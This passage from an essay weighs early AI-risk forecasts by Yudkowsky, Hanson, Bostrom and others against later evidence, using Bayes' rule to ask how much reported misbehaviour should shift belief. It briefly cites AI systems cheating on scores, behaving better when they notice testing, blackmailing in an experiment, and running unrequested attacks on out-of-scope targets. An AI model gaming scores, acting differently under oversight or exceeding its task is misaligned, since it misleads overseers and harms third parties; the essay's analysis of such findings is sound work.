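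Hanson's predictions about computing power were better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeded mainly when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, which is a fair description of the deep learning breakthrough in 2012. He also expected AI designs to become more alike, so that improving one would help the others. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them, which was part of why he thought one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

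They also disagreed about how much an AI would need to learn from human culture, and there is evidence for both views. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky soon pointed out, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead. Readers disputed even the verdicts that looked clear. One said Yudkowsky had been right that AIs wouldn't share what they learned, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Years later, Yudkowsky recalled having used the example of people designing cars without a "Car Design Cortex" in their brains, but the reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find it.

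Luke asked Claude, an AI, how accurate each of four documents seemed and which claims were most clearly false, then told it to check its own findings. The documents were Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, Omohundro's 2008 paper, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2013 conversation between Luke, Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and two others. Luke is presumably Luke Muehlhauser, who took part in that conversation. By his summary, the chapter and the book were mostly right about the general problem but mostly wrong about the kind of technology involved. Some of Omohundro's drives have appeared, though in systems unlike the ones he expected. Claude judged that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room" in the 2013 conversation.

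These verdicts are close to those in the table but support them only weakly. Luke writes that he hasn't vetted the assessments, and if he is Muehlhauser, he once ran Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei's company made Claude, the AI that did the judging, and Claude's training data probably included much of the argument about who was right.

### El Louadi's case that nothing has happened

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi argues that sixty years after Good predicted an intelligence explosion, there is still no example of one, or of the superintelligence and lethal misalignment that complete the early writers' case for danger. He writes that people conceived every major design improvement from 2023 to 2025, and that attempts at AI self-improvement made small gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off.

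El Louadi is right that no intelligence explosion had occurred, but his two charts provide little evidence of this. The first shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He explains that he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that converts computing power into expected performance. Because the formula is smooth, the line would have been smooth however the models had actually performed.

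The second chart compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, even if the models are improving faster than ever.

His claim that people did all the work also soon became outdated. In 2025, Google had already reported that AlphaEvolve, a system based on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's own training time by 1 percent. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues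 gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

An intelligence explosion should also make the models improve at an accelerating rate. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026. El Louadi's verdict on Good's prediction therefore still holds, although his explanation for it is now weaker.

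His account of misalignment was out of date when he wrote it. He says that models' tendency to flatter their users shows deference, the opposite of the cold pursuit of goals that the theory predicts. Five months earlier, METR had published its figures on cheating and Anthropic had published its blackmail experiment. He also writes that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but he cites no measurements. At least one measure has since worsened. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, it completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

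El Louadi is right that nobody has observed lethal misalignment. But both sides expected none before AI became far more capable, so its absence so far is little evidence for either side.

### What a correct prediction is worth

How much a success should change anyone's mind depends on whether the other side expected it too. Let $W$ be the worried view, that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals of its own and resist correction. On the rival view, AI is an ordinary technology whose faults engineers will find and fix. Suppose that someone gives the worried view a 10 percent chance, and then sees models behave differently under test. If that outcome had a probability of 0.8 on the worried view and 0.4 on its rival, Bayes' rule gives:

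$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.44} \approx 0.18$$

The probability rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Now suppose that the outcome is cheating on scores. Eurisko did this in the early 1980s, so a well-informed sceptic would have expected it as well. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is:

$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 0.11$$

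So the more common and better documented fault hardly changes the probability.

Failed predictions also count. If something happened that the worried view made half as likely as the rival view did, it would exactly cancel the increase from the first calculation and return the probability to 10 percent. The importance of huge data centres might be such an outcome for Yudkowsky's version of the worried view, which relied on a small team and a sudden leap. It would hardly matter for Wiener's version, because Wiener made no prediction about who would build the machine.

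Companies train models by scoring them, and this is probably the common cause of o3's cheating in METR's tasks, o1-preview's cheating at chess and the agents' interest in a scorer at Hugging Face. These results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Three independent successes like the first one would raise 10 percent to 47 percent, but these three would raise it by less.

People invent all these probabilities after they know the result. Hardly any sceptic wrote down in 2010 how likely it was that an AI would behave better when it noticed it was being tested. Someone who favours the worried view can always decide that sceptics would have thought the result very unlikely.

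### Alarms that nobody remembers

Yudkowsky has said that he thinks naming particular years harms clear thinking. He may be right, but leaving out dates also makes his forecasts hard to prove wrong. Most of the predictions marked "wrong" in the table give a date or say who would build AI and how. Most of those marked "borne out" describe a kind of fault, such as machines satisfying their instructions in unwelcome ways. Because they set no deadline, they would have counted as successes whether the fault appeared in 2015, 2026 or 2050.

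People also forget the early warnings that haven't come true. When Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct in 2002, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, three places above badly programmed superintelligence. He had in mind tiny self-replicating machines that could consume the living world. He set no deadline, so his warning hasn't strictly failed, but nobody has come close to building such machines. Few people now mention his ranking, while his warning about superintelligence has made him famous. Anyone who judges the early community by the warnings people still discuss will overestimate how well it forecast.

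The nanotechnology alarm is a reason to doubt the judgement of the people who raised it, but a much weaker reason to doubt their argument about AI, which doesn't depend on self-copying machines. Yudkowsky expected an AI to use nanotechnology once it was clever enough, but the agents at Hugging Face needed only a network connection.
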